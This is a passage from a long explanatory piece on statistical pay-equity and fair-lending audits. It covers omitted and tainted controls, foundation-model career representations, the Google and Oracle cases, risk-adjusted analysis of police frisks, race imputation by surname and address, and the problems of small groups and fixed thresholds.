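Two methods that cover the same people and use the same reference pay scale estimate the same quantity, so if their results differ by more than chance, at least one is wrong. By this test, most of the Swiss reduction corrected an error. Of the 23% fall in the private sector, 5 points came from dropping women without comparable men. The other 18 came from the more flexible equation and from matching, applied to the same women on the same scale. In the public sector, about 4 points came from dropping women and 45 from the changes in method. Likewise, citation gaps of 4.7% and 10.6% for the same papers can't both be right.

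The 6,000 and the 10,000 in the worked example are both correct. An employer that plans to close its gap by raising women's pay needs the men's scale, because the average woman there earns 6,000 less than that scale would give her. Someone who suspects that managers favour men would want to know that the average man earns 10,000 more than the women's scale would give him. Choosing between the two figures after seeing the results would be a mistake, and possibly dishonest. The single gender indicator is a reasonable first screen, but its estimate of 8,000 is not what any particular woman loses, and new starters in the example lose nothing.

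Dropping people from the comparison is also legitimate, as long as the auditor states who is left. Strittmatter and Wunsch matched women and men exactly on every recorded characteristic, which reduced the unexplained gap in the Swiss private sector to 4.2%, but that figure covers only 11% of the women who work there.

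## Which variables go into the model, and which should not

Strittmatter and Wunsch's 180 estimates all used the same recorded characteristics, so the differences between them came from method. An employer or its auditor also chooses which characteristics to hold constant, and can err by leaving out a factor that belongs in the comparison or by including one that discrimination has already affected.

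### Leaving out a factor that affects pay

An omitted variable affects pay and differs between women and men, but is missing from the model. In a linear regression it shifts the result by a predictable amount:

estimated gap = true gap + (effect of the missing factor × group difference in it)

Leaving a legitimate variable out of the model can exaggerate a pay gap or hide it. Suppose women at a company earn 3% less than men who are comparable in every legitimate respect, a gap of −3%. Each year of relevant experience adds 2% to pay, but the payroll file doesn't record experience. If women average two years less experience than men, the model estimates a gap of −3% + (2% × −2) = −7%. The underpayment is real, but the estimate is more than double the true figure, and the employer can rightly object. If women average two years more, the model estimates −3% + (2% × 2) = +1%, so women appear to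 be slightly ahead and the audit wrongly clears the employer.

The group difference in the formula is the one that remains among people who match on the other controls. For example, if the data include age, and age tracks experience closely for both sexes, leaving out experience does little harm.

Employers facing a discrimination suit often argue that no statistical analysis can capture everything that influences pay, according to Grundy, Mantoan and colleagues (2023), in *Expert Witness Considerations in EEO Class and Representative Actions*. (They write from the employers' side, since their law firm, Orrick, represented Oracle.) Managers may pay extra for a skill that the data don't record, and the model will then predict individual salaries badly. But the formula shows that if women and men have that skill equally often, leaving it out doesn't change the estimated gap. An employer that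 blames a gap on a missing factor therefore has to show both that the factor affects pay and that men have more of it.

### Job grade and other tainted controls

A hypothetical company pays every senior employee 100,000 and every junior employee 60,000. Of its 100 men, 60 are senior, compared with 40 of its 100 women, and everyone else is junior. Men average 84,000 and women 76,000, a raw gap of 9.5%. The gap falls to zero once the model holds grade constant, because women and men in the same grade earn the same.

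Now suppose that 20 of the junior women deserved promotion and managers refused them because they were women. With fair promotions, 60 women would be senior too, and there would be no raw gap. Each of the 20 loses 40,000 a year, yet the gap adjusted for job grade is still zero. Job grade is a tainted control in this company because managers discriminated when they decided who was promoted.

The payroll file would look the same if the 20 women had lacked the skills for the senior grade. Grade would then belong in the model, and leaving it out would make the model falsely report that women are underpaid by 9.5%. The true figure could also fall outside the range from zero to 9.5%. If the women were better qualified than the men, fair promotions might have made 70 women senior, and the company would be underpaying women by more than the raw gap.

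Holding women back can even make men look underpaid. Suppose managers give the 20 women who were held back an extra 3,000 each because they are overqualified for junior work. Junior women now average 61,000 and junior men 60,000. An auditor who compared pay within grades would recommend raises for the junior men, although each of the 20 women still earns 37,000 less than she should.

The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this kind of error included-variable bias. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) recounts his argument about *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court established the doctrine of disparate impact. Duke Power required a high-school diploma for promotion. The rule drastically limited the number of eligible Black employees, and the Court found that it had little relation to job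 performance. A regression that held diplomas constant would probably have shown a smaller racial gap, but this would not have been a defence, because the diploma rule itself was in dispute.

The same mistake can hide deliberate discrimination. American lenders used to refuse mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Jung and colleagues point out that an analysis of redlining would find no racial discrimination if it controlled for the borrower's neighbourhood.

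Some suspect variables also contain legitimate information, so dropping them all is not a solution. A zip code may stand in for race where neighbourhoods are segregated, but it may also tell a lender something relevant. Ayres suggested keeping such variables in the model and capping their coefficients at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues doubt that analysts could determine and defend the caps in practice.

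### Whole careers as a control

More detailed data reduces the risk of leaving out something relevant. Economists who study the gender pay gap usually summarise a person's career as a few numbers, such as years of full-time and part-time work, plus a broad code for the current occupation. Two managers with 15 years' experience then look identical even if one spent ten of those years as an engineer and the other as a bookkeeper.

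*Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models* (Vafa, Athey and Blei, 2024) replaced these summaries with the whole sequence of jobs. Vafa and colleagues used CAREER, a foundation model, which is trained on a very large dataset and then adapted, or "fine-tuned", for a particular task. CAREER learned from about 24 million résumés to predict a person's next job, and in doing so learned to compress a career into a list of numbers, called a representation. They fine-tuned it on 91,391 observations from 1990 to 2019 in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American families since 1968.

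A representation is a function of the whole career, but compression discards information, so it can still cause omitted-variable bias. Vafa and colleagues derived a formula for the exact amount. With men's pay as the reference, it comes to:

bias = (number of men ÷ number of women) × average over the men of (pay error × odds error)

The pay error is the average pay of men with the same representation, minus the average pay of men with the same full history. The odds error is the number of women per man among people with the same representation, minus the number among people with the same full history.

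Suppose a company has 100 male and 100 female managers. Half of the men and a tenth of the women used to be engineers. Former engineers earn 120,000 and other managers 100,000, whatever their sex, so the true adjusted gap is zero. Men average 110,000 and women 102,000. If the representation no longer records who used to be an engineer, the model treats all managers as alike and gives a gap of −8,000.

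The formula gives the same figure. For a former engineer, the pay error is 110,000 − 120,000 = −10,000. There is one woman per man among all the managers but 0.2 among former engineers, so the odds error is 0.8 and the product of the two errors is −8,000. For the other men, the errors are +10,000 and −0.8, which again gives −8,000. If men and women had been engineers equally often, the odds errors would be zero and so would the bias.

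The bias depends on the product of the pay error and the odds error, so training a model only to predict pay accurately is risky. The model may drop a career detail that barely improves pay predictions but sharply separates women from men, and a small pay error is then multiplied by a large odds error. Double machine learning predicts gender as well as pay for much the same reason. Vafa and colleagues show that the bias from ordinary fine-tuning can be arbitrarily large unless the model recovers the exact relationship between career history and pay.

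They tried three other ways to fine-tune the model. Multi-task fine-tuning trains it to predict pay and gender together, and projection fine-tuning alternates between the two. Difference-based fine-tuning first predicts pay and gender separately. It then trains a new representation on what those predictions miss, to capture how pay differs between women and men with the same history.

Nobody can calculate the bias from real data, because that would require knowing the full relationship that the representation is meant to approximate. Vafa and colleagues therefore took real careers and generated artificial genders and wages for them, so they knew the true gap. Across 27 settings, all three methods estimated the gap better than ordinary fine-tuning. Their advantage was largest when many features of a career influenced both gender and pay.

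On the real survey data, the ratio of women's to men's hourly wages depended heavily on the controls:

| What the analysis holds constant | Female-to-male wage ratio |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.775 |
| Usual summaries of experience, education and job (linear regression) | 0.886 |
| The same, plus full career history (projection) | 0.904 |
| The same, plus full career history (multi-task) | 0.907 |
| The same, plus full career history (difference-based) | 0.934 |

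Career history reduces the unexplained shortfall from 11.4% to between 6.6% and 9.6%, depending on the method. That three-point range is wider than the 1.8-point gap between the regression and the projection method. The published standard errors, around a tenth of a point, don't reflect this variation between methods because they are calculated as if each trained model were fixed. Vafa and colleagues prefer the 6.6% estimate because the difference-based method, which produced it, scored best on a validation measure. But that measure relies on other models' predictions of pay and gender, and they acknowledge that it is sensitive to those predictions.

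Ordinary fine-tuning predicted pay more accurately than any of the three methods that protect against the bias. It accounted for 51.5% of the variation in pay among people the model had not seen, compared with 50.3% for projection, 46.8% for multi-task and 42.8% for the standard regression. An auditor who chose software by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the version with no protection against the bias.

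The extra detail mattered most for older workers. Among those aged 25 to 34, who have little history to record, it explained almost none of the gap. An employer with a young workforce may therefore gain little from such a model.

### Engineers who became managers

To find what the standard regression had missed, Vafa and colleagues grouped people in the same current occupation by their earlier jobs and looked for the groups that best predicted pay. One group was managers who had been computer scientists or engineering technicians. They were 83% male and earned more than other managers.

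Vafa and colleagues suggest that these managers may have different skills. They may also do different work, since the survey has no occupational code for an engineering manager. If either is true, the standard regression omitted a legitimate factor and overstated the unexplained gap.

But women may also have had less chance to follow that path. If so, career history is a tainted control, and a model that captures it more completely moves more discrimination into the explained part. The survey can't show whether this happened because it records the jobs people held, not the ones they sought. Vafa and colleagues write that if career histories account for the gap, policies to close it might target career pathways instead of bargaining or wage setting.

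In an audit of an employer, it matters whether the employer itself caused the difference in background between its male and female managers. If a university turned a woman away from an engineering course 20 years ago, her present employer had no part in it, so comparing her with male managers who also lack an engineering background is a reasonable test of how the employer sets pay. If the employer promoted its male engineers and overlooked its female ones, the same comparison would hide the effect of its own promotion decisions.

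An auditor can deal with this by controlling only for jobs held before joining the company and auditing internal moves separately. That still leaves some discrimination by previous employers in the explained part, as with Disney's old practice of asking candidates about their previous pay.

### Controlling only for risk

Jung and colleagues handle suspect variables with a different method, risk-adjusted regression. It uses all the recorded information, but only as far as that information predicts the outcome the decision is supposed to be about. They applied it to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011.

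Police officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person is carrying a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups as for white pedestrians. When Jung and colleagues controlled for everything the officers had recorded before the frisk, the ratio fell to about 1.2.

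Risk-adjusted regression replaces that long list of controls with a single one:

1. Using the frisks from 2008 and 2009, train a model to predict whether an officer will find a weapon. The model can use everything recorded before the frisk, including race.
2. Apply the model to every stop in 2010 and 2011, including those without a frisk, to estimate the risk that the person was armed.
3. Compare how often officers frisked people of different races, holding only that risk constant.

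Among stopped pedestrians who were equally likely to be armed, Black and Hispanic pedestrians had about twice the odds of being frisked as white pedestrians. The raw disparity was smaller because the white pedestrians whom police stopped were more likely to carry a weapon. An estimated 2.7% of them did, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians.

The regression with all the controls gave a much smaller disparity because some of those controls, such as "furtive movements", correlate with race but poorly predict whether someone has a weapon. Holding them constant treats them as good reasons to frisk someone. Police might have reason to apply different standards in different places, so Jung and colleagues also controlled for precinct and type of location. The ratio stayed at 2.0 for Black pedestrians and fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic pedestrians.

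Jung and colleagues showed that the two regressions measure different things by simulating ten million stops in which race played no direct part in the decision to frisk. The decisions were still poorly matched to risk, so Black pedestrians had 1.6 times the odds of being frisked of equally risky white pedestrians. The regression with all the controls found almost no disparity, which correctly reflected that officers hadn't used race but missed the unjustified effect of their practice. The risk-adjusted method came very close to the true figure.

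Pay auditors can't easily copy this method. They would need a measure of what each employee contributes, which is harder to establish than whether someone has a weapon. Many employers have only performance ratings, which come from managers and may be biased too. Revenue might work for sales staff if managers assign the best customers fairly. The method suits lending better, because banks record who repays. Even there, an analyst has to assume that rejected applicants would have repaid at the same rate as accepted ones with the same records.

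### Google and the level of the job

Google's pay analysis for 2018 found that the company was underpaying some of its men. *Ensuring we pay fairly and equitably*, a Google blog post from March 2019, describes the process. Google first models each person's pay from the market rate for the job, location, level and performance rating. Managers may set a different amount if they give a clear reason. The company then checks each job group for pay differences by gender and race, and raises pay in any group where it finds a statistically significant difference.

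Among Level 4 software engineers, a particularly large group, men had received less discretionary money than women. Across the company, Google raised the pay of 10,677 people at a cost of $9.7 million, or about $900 each. Shoot (2019) noted in *Fortune* that Google did not specify how many of them were men.

Critics objected that the analysis took each person's level as given. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google says it’s underpaying male software engineers* describes the case of Kelly Ellis, a former software engineer who was suing the company. She alleged that Google hired her at entry level despite her four years' experience, and hired a man with similar experience one level higher. If that happened, comparing Ellis with other entry-level engineers could not reveal it.

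Both sides could be right. In the two-grade company, junior men look underpaid because managers use higher pay to partly make up for keeping women in the junior grade who should be senior. Something similar could have happened among Google's Level 4 engineers, though the blog post contains no evidence either way. To find out, an analyst would have to compare the levels at which Google hired women and men with similar qualifications.

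Google accepted part of the criticism. The post says that levelling, performance ratings and promotion all affect pay, and announces a review of them, starting with how the company assigns levels to new employees. The main pay analysis still controlled for role, level, location and performance, according to *Our annual pay equity review* (Setty, 2019), published that December.

Ellis's suit became a class action on behalf of women in six job categories. In 2021 the court held that statistical analysis could show whether Google applied its pay factors consistently within job codes. It saw no need to resolve the opposing experts' disagreement at that stage. The parties later settled for $118 million, according to Grundy and colleagues.

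### Oracle and the work people do

The central objection in the US government's case against Oracle was the opposite one, that the government's statistical model controlled for too little. In January 2017 the U.S. Department of Labor (2017) announced a lawsuit alleging that Oracle paid white men more than other employees with the same job title. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the regression behind the original claim controlled for job title and career level, among other things.

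The case that went to trial in December 2019 was broader. The government claimed that Oracle underpaid women and Asian and Black employees in certain job functions and discriminated in assigning them jobs. *OFCCP Gets Extension To Keep Oracle Pay Bias Case Alive* (Gurrieri, 2020) puts the alleged underpayment at $400 million. The claims are connected because if Oracle steered women into worse-paid jobs, then the job is a tainted control, and an analyst should not compare women only with men in the same job.

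Judge Richard Clark recommended dismissing the whole case in September 2020. The government's expert, the economist Janice Madden, had analysed pay across broad job functions, and he found that she had not compared people who did similar work. He also called her measures of education and experience "very rough estimates". Both are forms of the omitted-variable objection, because the analysis left out similarity of work and measured education and experience badly.

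JD Supra's *OFCCP Loses Oracle Case At Trial* (2020) quotes the judge's finding that the model "does not attempt to study steering". The judge thought the main influence on the job a person ended up in was the job they had applied for, and Madden had presented no statistics that accounted for this. He also found little other evidence of steering.

This criticism of the steering analysis is statistically sound. A pay gap between functions or grades shows that women and men hold different jobs, but not how they came to hold them. To argue that a control is tainted, an auditor needs separate evidence about the decision that produced it. The job a person applies for may also be tainted, since a recruiter may have suggested it. Even so, comparing the job each person sought with the job Oracle offered would have tested the steering claim more directly than comparing salaries.

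The government did not appeal. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Statement by OFCCP Director Craig Leen Regarding Updates Between OFCCP and Oracle* (2020) gives two reasons: the government was unlikely to win, and the agency "no longer evaluates compensation in the manner rejected" by the judge. Oracle agreed in turn to drop a lawsuit challenging the agency's enforcement authority. As a result, no higher tribunal ruled on the choice of controls.

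A narrower comparison had similar problems. In *Jewett v. Oracle*, a private suit, the women's lawyers relied on David Neumark, later the expert in the Disney case, and argued that people with the same job code did similar work. A California judge let the case proceed as a class action in 2020 but reversed that decision in July 2022. Grundy and colleagues report that the judge concluded Neumark's analysis did not account for Oracle's defences, which depended on witnesses' testimony about what influenced pay. The judge also questioned whether evidence common to the whole class could prove that people with the same code did similar work.

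Another government case, against the manufacturer Analogic, failed in 2019 partly because the expert had left out variables that the company used to decide pay increases. But a rule that models must include whatever the employer uses would, on its own, have let Duke Power insist on a control for diplomas. A factor that an employer uses belongs in a test of whether the employer applied its own criteria evenly to women and men. An auditor who wants to know whether the criteria themselves disadvantage women has to leave the factor out, or show that it measures something the job requires.

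### How strong would a missing factor have to be?

No auditor can collect every factor that an employer or a claimant might name. The main reply to this problem is sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst calculates how strong a missing factor would have to be to overturn the result. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published a widely used version for linear regression in 2020, in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*. The size of the bias is:

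bias = standard error × √(degrees of freedom) × √(P × G ÷ (1 − G))

The standard error measures the uncertainty in the estimated gap, and the degrees of freedom are roughly the number of employees minus the number of coefficients in the model. The existing controls leave some of the variation in gender unexplained, and G is the share of that remainder that the missing factor would explain. P is the corresponding share of the variation in pay that the controls and gender together leave unexplained. An analyst doesn't know P or G but can try different values.

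Suppose an audit of about 1,000 employees finds that women earn 3% less than comparable men, with a standard error of 0.75%. To remove the gap entirely, a missing factor would have to account for about 12% of the remaining variation in both pay and gender. Cinelli and Hazlett call this figure the robustness value and suggest comparing it with the strength of a variable already in the model. If education accounts for 2% of each, an employer could explain away the gap only by naming a missing factor several times as strong as education.

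The same arithmetic would apply if the audit had found no gap. With the same standard error, a missing factor of the same strength could be hiding a true gap of 3%. An employer that publishes an adjusted gap of zero could also publish how large a gap such a factor could hide.

*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov et al., 2022) extends the approach to machine learning, with a bound that doesn't require a linear pay equation. The bound depends on how much the missing factor would improve the prediction of pay and how much it would change the weights that make the two groups comparable. Vafa and colleagues describe their own formula for career histories as a special case of this work.

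Jung and colleagues ran a related test on the police data. They assumed that officers noticed but didn't record some yes-or-no fact, such as whether a pedestrian gave a suspicious answer to a question. This fact could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and it could be more common in one racial group than another. Black and Hispanic pedestrians still had higher odds of a frisk than equally risky white pedestrians.

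To choose the limit of three, Jung and colleagues deleted 20 recorded circumstances from their simulated stops, where they knew the true disparity. The range of estimates under that limit easily included the true disparity. Deleting the circumstances changed the estimates very little. Some had little relation to risk, others were predictive but rare, and most were only moderately correlated with race.

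A sensitivity analysis still depends on judgement about what is plausible. In a poor payroll file, even the best variable may be weak, so a missing factor several times as strong may be quite ordinary. The analysis also can't show that such a factor exists, or that it would be a legitimate basis for pay. Managers' personal liking for some employees could account for 12% of the remaining variation in both pay and gender, but it would not be a defence.

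Sensitivity analysis for missing factors does not address tainted controls, because it treats the existing controls as a fair basis for comparison. In the two-grade company, the analyst would work out how strong a missing factor must be to hide a gap within grades, but the women lost pay because they were less likely to be in the higher grade. An auditor can report both results, a gap of 9.5% without controlling for grade and zero with it, much as Neumark gave a broad and a narrow comparison for Disney. To decide which figure is closer to the effect of discrimination, the auditor needs to know who was qualified for promotion, who applied and whom the managers chose, and a payroll file usually contains none of this.

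## Missing group labels, small groups and thresholds

The calculations so far work only if the auditor knows which group each person belongs to and has enough people to compare. Payroll files nearly always record gender, but they often lack race or disability. In the United States, lenders generally may not ask borrowers about race unless the loan is a mortgage. An auditor who needs the missing labels has to infer them.

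### Inferring race from a name and an address

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US fair-lending law, did not have data on the race of car-loan borrowers. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* describes how the agency built a proxy with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to a group from their surname and address. This analysis supported a $98 million fine against a car lender, according to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018).

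With invented figures and only two groups, BISG works as follows for a borrower named Carter:

1. Look up the surname in census tables. Suppose 60% of people named Carter are white and 40% are Black.
2. Look up the neighbourhood. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the country's white residents live there, and 6 in 10,000 of its Black residents.
3. Multiply the two figures for each group. This gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black.
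4. Divide each result by their total, 3.0. The borrower has a 20% probability of being white and an 80% probability of being Black.

The multiplication in step 3 is valid only if surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this condition often fails, for example because relatives with the same surname live near each other. They tested a version of the method that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. When they labelled each voter with the most probable race, 32% of Black voters were labelled white, and 22% of the voters labelled Black were white.

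Census tables of names cover only a few broad groups and rarely exist outside the United States. Language models may fill the gap, since their training text often mentions people's names alongside their ethnicity or religion (*Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, 2026). In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) had a language model list typical surnames for each group. The Asian list included "Lee", although most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black. Scores based on the lists alone were therefore unreliable, but the method did about as well as BISG after a correction for where each group lives.

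### How wrong labels change a gap

Many auditors give each person the most probable label and then compare the groups as if the labels were correct. Each labelled group then contains some members of the other, which makes the two look more alike. Chasalow and colleagues derive the size of the effect within one neighbourhood, assuming that people of the same race there have the same chances whatever their surname:

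measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of wrong labels in one group − share of wrong labels in the other)

If 20% of the people labelled Black are white and 10% of those labelled white are Black, a true gap of 10 points comes out as 7.

Guessing people's group from their neighbourhood can make a gap look larger than it is. Chen and colleagues imagine a rich neighbourhood where 70 of 100 people belong to an advantaged group, and a poor one where 30 of 100 do. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged finds a gap of 100 points.

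The auditor can instead use the probabilities as weights, so that the borrower named Carter counts as 0.8 of a Black borrower and 0.2 of a white one. In the two-neighbourhood example, this gives the correct answer of 40 points. But weighting fails when the lender treats people with similar names and addresses differently because of their race, so it is least reliable for detecting direct discrimination. Suppose half the applicants in every neighbourhood are Black and surnames give no information about race. A lender could reject every Black applicant and approve every white one, and the weighted gap would still be zero, because each applicant counts equally towards both groups.

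Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which do record race. They inferred race from neighbourhood alone. The labels overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the weights understated them. Requiring more certainty before assigning a label made the overstatement worse. It also left more applicants without a label, with 63% unlabelled at a 90% cut-off compared with 6.5% at 50%.

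Xin and colleagues found that inferred labels overstated one difference in premiums and understated another in the same dataset. They matched the North Carolina voters to average car-insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and gender. By self-reported race, premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters. If the inferred labels had only mixed the groups, the difference would have fallen to $1.71. It rose to $3.42 because labelling errors and premiums both vary by neighbourhood. For Hispanic voters, the inferred labels slightly understated the difference. These premiums are local averages for a standard driver, so neighbourhood probably matters more here than in an audit of individual prices.

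In small-business lending, BISG made the racial gap in approval rates look smaller. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, classified about 12,000 loan applicants by race from their LinkedIn photographs. By this measure, the approval rate for Black applicants was 2.3 percentage points lower than for others, but by BISG it was only 1.3 points lower. The photographs are also a proxy, but in a separate set of loans that recorded race, the photo-based labels had a correlation of 0.87 with what borrowers reported, compared with 0.52 for BISG.

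An auditor who has only inferred labels can't tell whether the estimated gap is too large or too small. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, proved that names and addresses generally can't determine the true gap, only a range that contains it. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in a neighbourhood where 80 applicants are white and 20 are Black. It could have approved all the Black applicants and 50% of the white ones, or no Black applicants and 75% of the white ones. The true gap could therefore be anything from 50 points in favour of Black applicants to 75 points against them. Distinctive surnames narrow the range, sometimes enough to show that a disparity exists.

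Any single figure from inferred labels therefore depends on an assumption that can't be tested with the data. Asking people their race would be better where the law allows it. Xin and colleagues also mention trusted intermediaries, which could hold the answers and run the comparison without revealing them to the company.

### Ten men and ten women

Even when every label is correct, a group may be too small for its average to mean much. Suppose a category of workers contains 10 men and 10 women, and their pay varies by 15% around the average (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to gender. The standard error of the gap between women and men is:

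15% × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 6.7 points

An employer that treats everyone equally will then have a gap of at least 5%, in either direction, about 46% of the time. With 20 such categories, it should expect about nine false alarms. In the European Union, an employer can be required to justify or remedy a gap of that size.

The payroll covers every employee rather than a sample, so it gives the actual gap in what these 20 people earn, with no sampling error. But to find out whether gender influenced their pay, the auditor still has to compare that gap with the gaps that ordinary differences between individuals would produce anyway.

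Noise also causes false clearances. If the employer really underpays the women in this category by 8%, their measured shortfall will be under 5% about a third of the time.

The California Commission on the Status of Women and Girls recommends a simpler test for groups too small for regression. It compares the share of men and the share of women who earn more than the group's median. In the example, ten of the 20 people would earn more than the median, and about five of those ten would be men if gender made no difference. By an exact calculation, at least eight of the ten would have to be men for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The test doesn't account for how much more the people above the median earn.

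In a category of three men and three women, no result could be conclusive, because even the most extreme split, with every man earning more than every woman or the reverse, would occur by chance one time in ten. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) makes the same point about small subgroups in audits of AI systems and calculates how extreme a result would have to be to be conclusive for each group size.

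Another approach is to estimate the gap in a small category using data from the rest of the company as well. Stehlík (2026), in *Pay gap estimation for small worker categories*, suggests a hierarchical model, which pulls the estimates for small groups towards the overall average and leaves those for large groups almost unchanged. Suppose the average gap across a company is 2%, the true gaps in its categories typically differ from that average by 3 points, and the category of 20 people has a measured gap of 10%. The model would estimate that category's true gap at 3.3%.

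Stehlík asks whether pulling a gap below 5% in this way improves the estimate or masks a real gap. Across many categories, the estimates should be more accurate on average if the categories are alike in the way the model assumes. But if one manager has underpaid the women in one small team, the model will treat most of the evidence as noise. The model can also report a probability, which Stehlík finds more useful than a yes-or-no result. In the example, there is a 27% chance that the true gap exceeds 5%, which seems reason enough to look at how that team's pay was set.

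### Fixed thresholds and significance tests

A fixed threshold flags any gap above a certain size, while a significance test flags gaps of any size that would rarely occur by chance. At the usual 5% level, the employer with 20 small categories would expect one false alarm instead of nine. But the test misses most real gaps in small groups, as the table shows for pay that varies by 15%.

| People in the category | Chance of a 5% gap under equal treatment | Smallest gap the test flags | Chance that the test flags a true 5% gap |
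|---|---|---|---|
| 10 men, 10 women | 46% | 13.1% | 12% |
| 30 men, 30 women | 20% | 7.6% | 25% |
| 100 men, 100 women | 2% | 4.2% | 65% |
| 1,000 men, 1,000 women | almost 0% | 1.3% | almost 100% |

Significance tests therefore favour small employers. A firm with ten men and ten women could underpay the women by 10% and still pass about two times in three. A firm with a thousand of each would fail with a measured gap of 1.5%. Disney's size partly explains why a gap of 0.81% could be so unlikely to arise by chance.

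Hiring audits have the same problem. If five of ten men and four of ten women advance, the impact ratio is 0.8 and the tool meets the four-fifths rule. If one fewer woman advances, the ratio is 0.6 and the tool fails. With large groups, a tool that advances 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women has a ratio of 0.96, yet chance would produce a difference that large only about once in 200 times. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) used data from thousands of applicants and relied mainly on the ratio for this reason.

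*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, notes that the four-fifths rule does not account for sampling error. This makes the rule easy to enforce but easy to trigger in a small sample. The ratio fell below the rule's 0.8 threshold in one of the paper's 34 comparisons. That comparison used only 24 invented profiles, and the disadvantaged group was applicants with names typical of white men.

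US law doesn't settle which threshold an audit should use. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that programmers have mistaken a rule of thumb for the legal test, and that significance tests are better because they are more consistent. But courts have disagreed about whether a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court accepted a difference of about 1% as initial evidence of disparate impact. Another federal appeals court had earlier dismissed a difference of 4.5% as trivial.

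An auditor can combine a size threshold with a significance test. Logib, the Swiss government's pay-analysis tool, flags an employer only if its adjusted gap exceeds 5% by a statistically significant amount, according to the Swiss Federal Office for Gender Equality (2023). On a one-sided test, an employer with 50 men and 50 women, and a standard deviation in pay of 15%, would be flagged only if its measured gap was above about 10%. The office reports that a review of the threshold found that Logib almost never wrongly flags an employer, but "exonerates" a great many with large unexplained gaps.

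Reversing the burden of proof would remove the advantage for small employers. To pass, an employer would have to show that its gap is probably below 5%. But with ten men and ten women, even a measured gap of zero is compatible with a true gap of 13% in either direction, so no firm of that size could pass.

I think auditors should publish the range along with the gap, and stop treating a non-significant result as a clearance. They can also work out beforehand how many people the comparison needs. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives methods for doing this in audits of AI classifiers. In the pay example, an auditor needs about 140 men and 140 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5%. If a category has only 20 people, the auditor can read their files and ask how the employer set each salary.

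### Gaps that averages hide

A fixed threshold can miss a pattern that is obvious across a whole company. Suppose a company has 20 job categories, each with ten men and ten women, and women earn 4.9% less than men in every one. No category reaches a 5% threshold. But across all 200 men and 200 women, the standard error of the average gap is 1.5 points, and chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand times. An auditor should therefore test the categories together as well as separately.

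Pooling alone is not enough, because gaps in opposite directions cancel, between divisions of a company or within a single category.

Women who belong to an ethnic minority can be underpaid even when an audit finds no gap for women or for the minority. Take a category with these average salaries:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 49,500 (90 people) | 50,500 (90 people) |
| Minority | 54,500 (10 people) | 45,500 (10 people) |

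If men and women at a company both average 50,000 in pay, and so do white and minority employees, an audit by gender and an audit by race would each find no gap, even if minority women earn 8% less than white men and 17% less than minority men. Pay gaps are unlikely to cancel out exactly in practice, but averages often dilute them. If an employer underpays ten of its 100 women by 20%, the average for all women falls by only 2%.

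Comparing every combination of race and gender can help, but the groups soon become too small for reliable comparison. With ten minority women and 100 men, and a standard deviation in pay of 15%, the women would have to earn about 10% less than the men before the gap was statistically significant. An auditor who checks many combinations will also find some that look discriminatory by chance.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured how much of the apparent harm to groups defined by both race and sex is noise. He trained models on US census data and applied standard methods for making their predictions fairer. When a method narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it also made results worse for these combined groups 69.9% of the time. But when he reran the unadjusted model with a different random seed, which also changed the sample, the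 same pattern appeared 55.0% of the time. An audit that published only the first figure would greatly exaggerate the harm these methods cause.

Inferred labels make combined disadvantages even harder to detect, because BISG is less accurate for some women than for men. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) used the records of more than 38 million voters in six US states. A version of BISG that includes first names correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. Much of the difference arises because women who marry a man of another race often take his surname. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had married a man of another race and changed their surname, the method correctly classified 10.9% by their current surname and 50.6% by their earlier one.

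These women may also differ from others of their race in the outcome the auditor is measuring. Among Asian voters, a leading method for correcting BISG estimates nearly doubled the gap between women and men in party support. The effect on a pay audit could be much smaller. About 13% of the Asian women in the voter records had the surname of a partner of another race. If BISG gave those women a 10% probability of being Asian and gave other Asian women 60%, and those women earned 10% more than the others, Dasanaike's formula implies that the estimated average pay for Asian women would be about 1% too low, which is a fifth of a 5% threshold.

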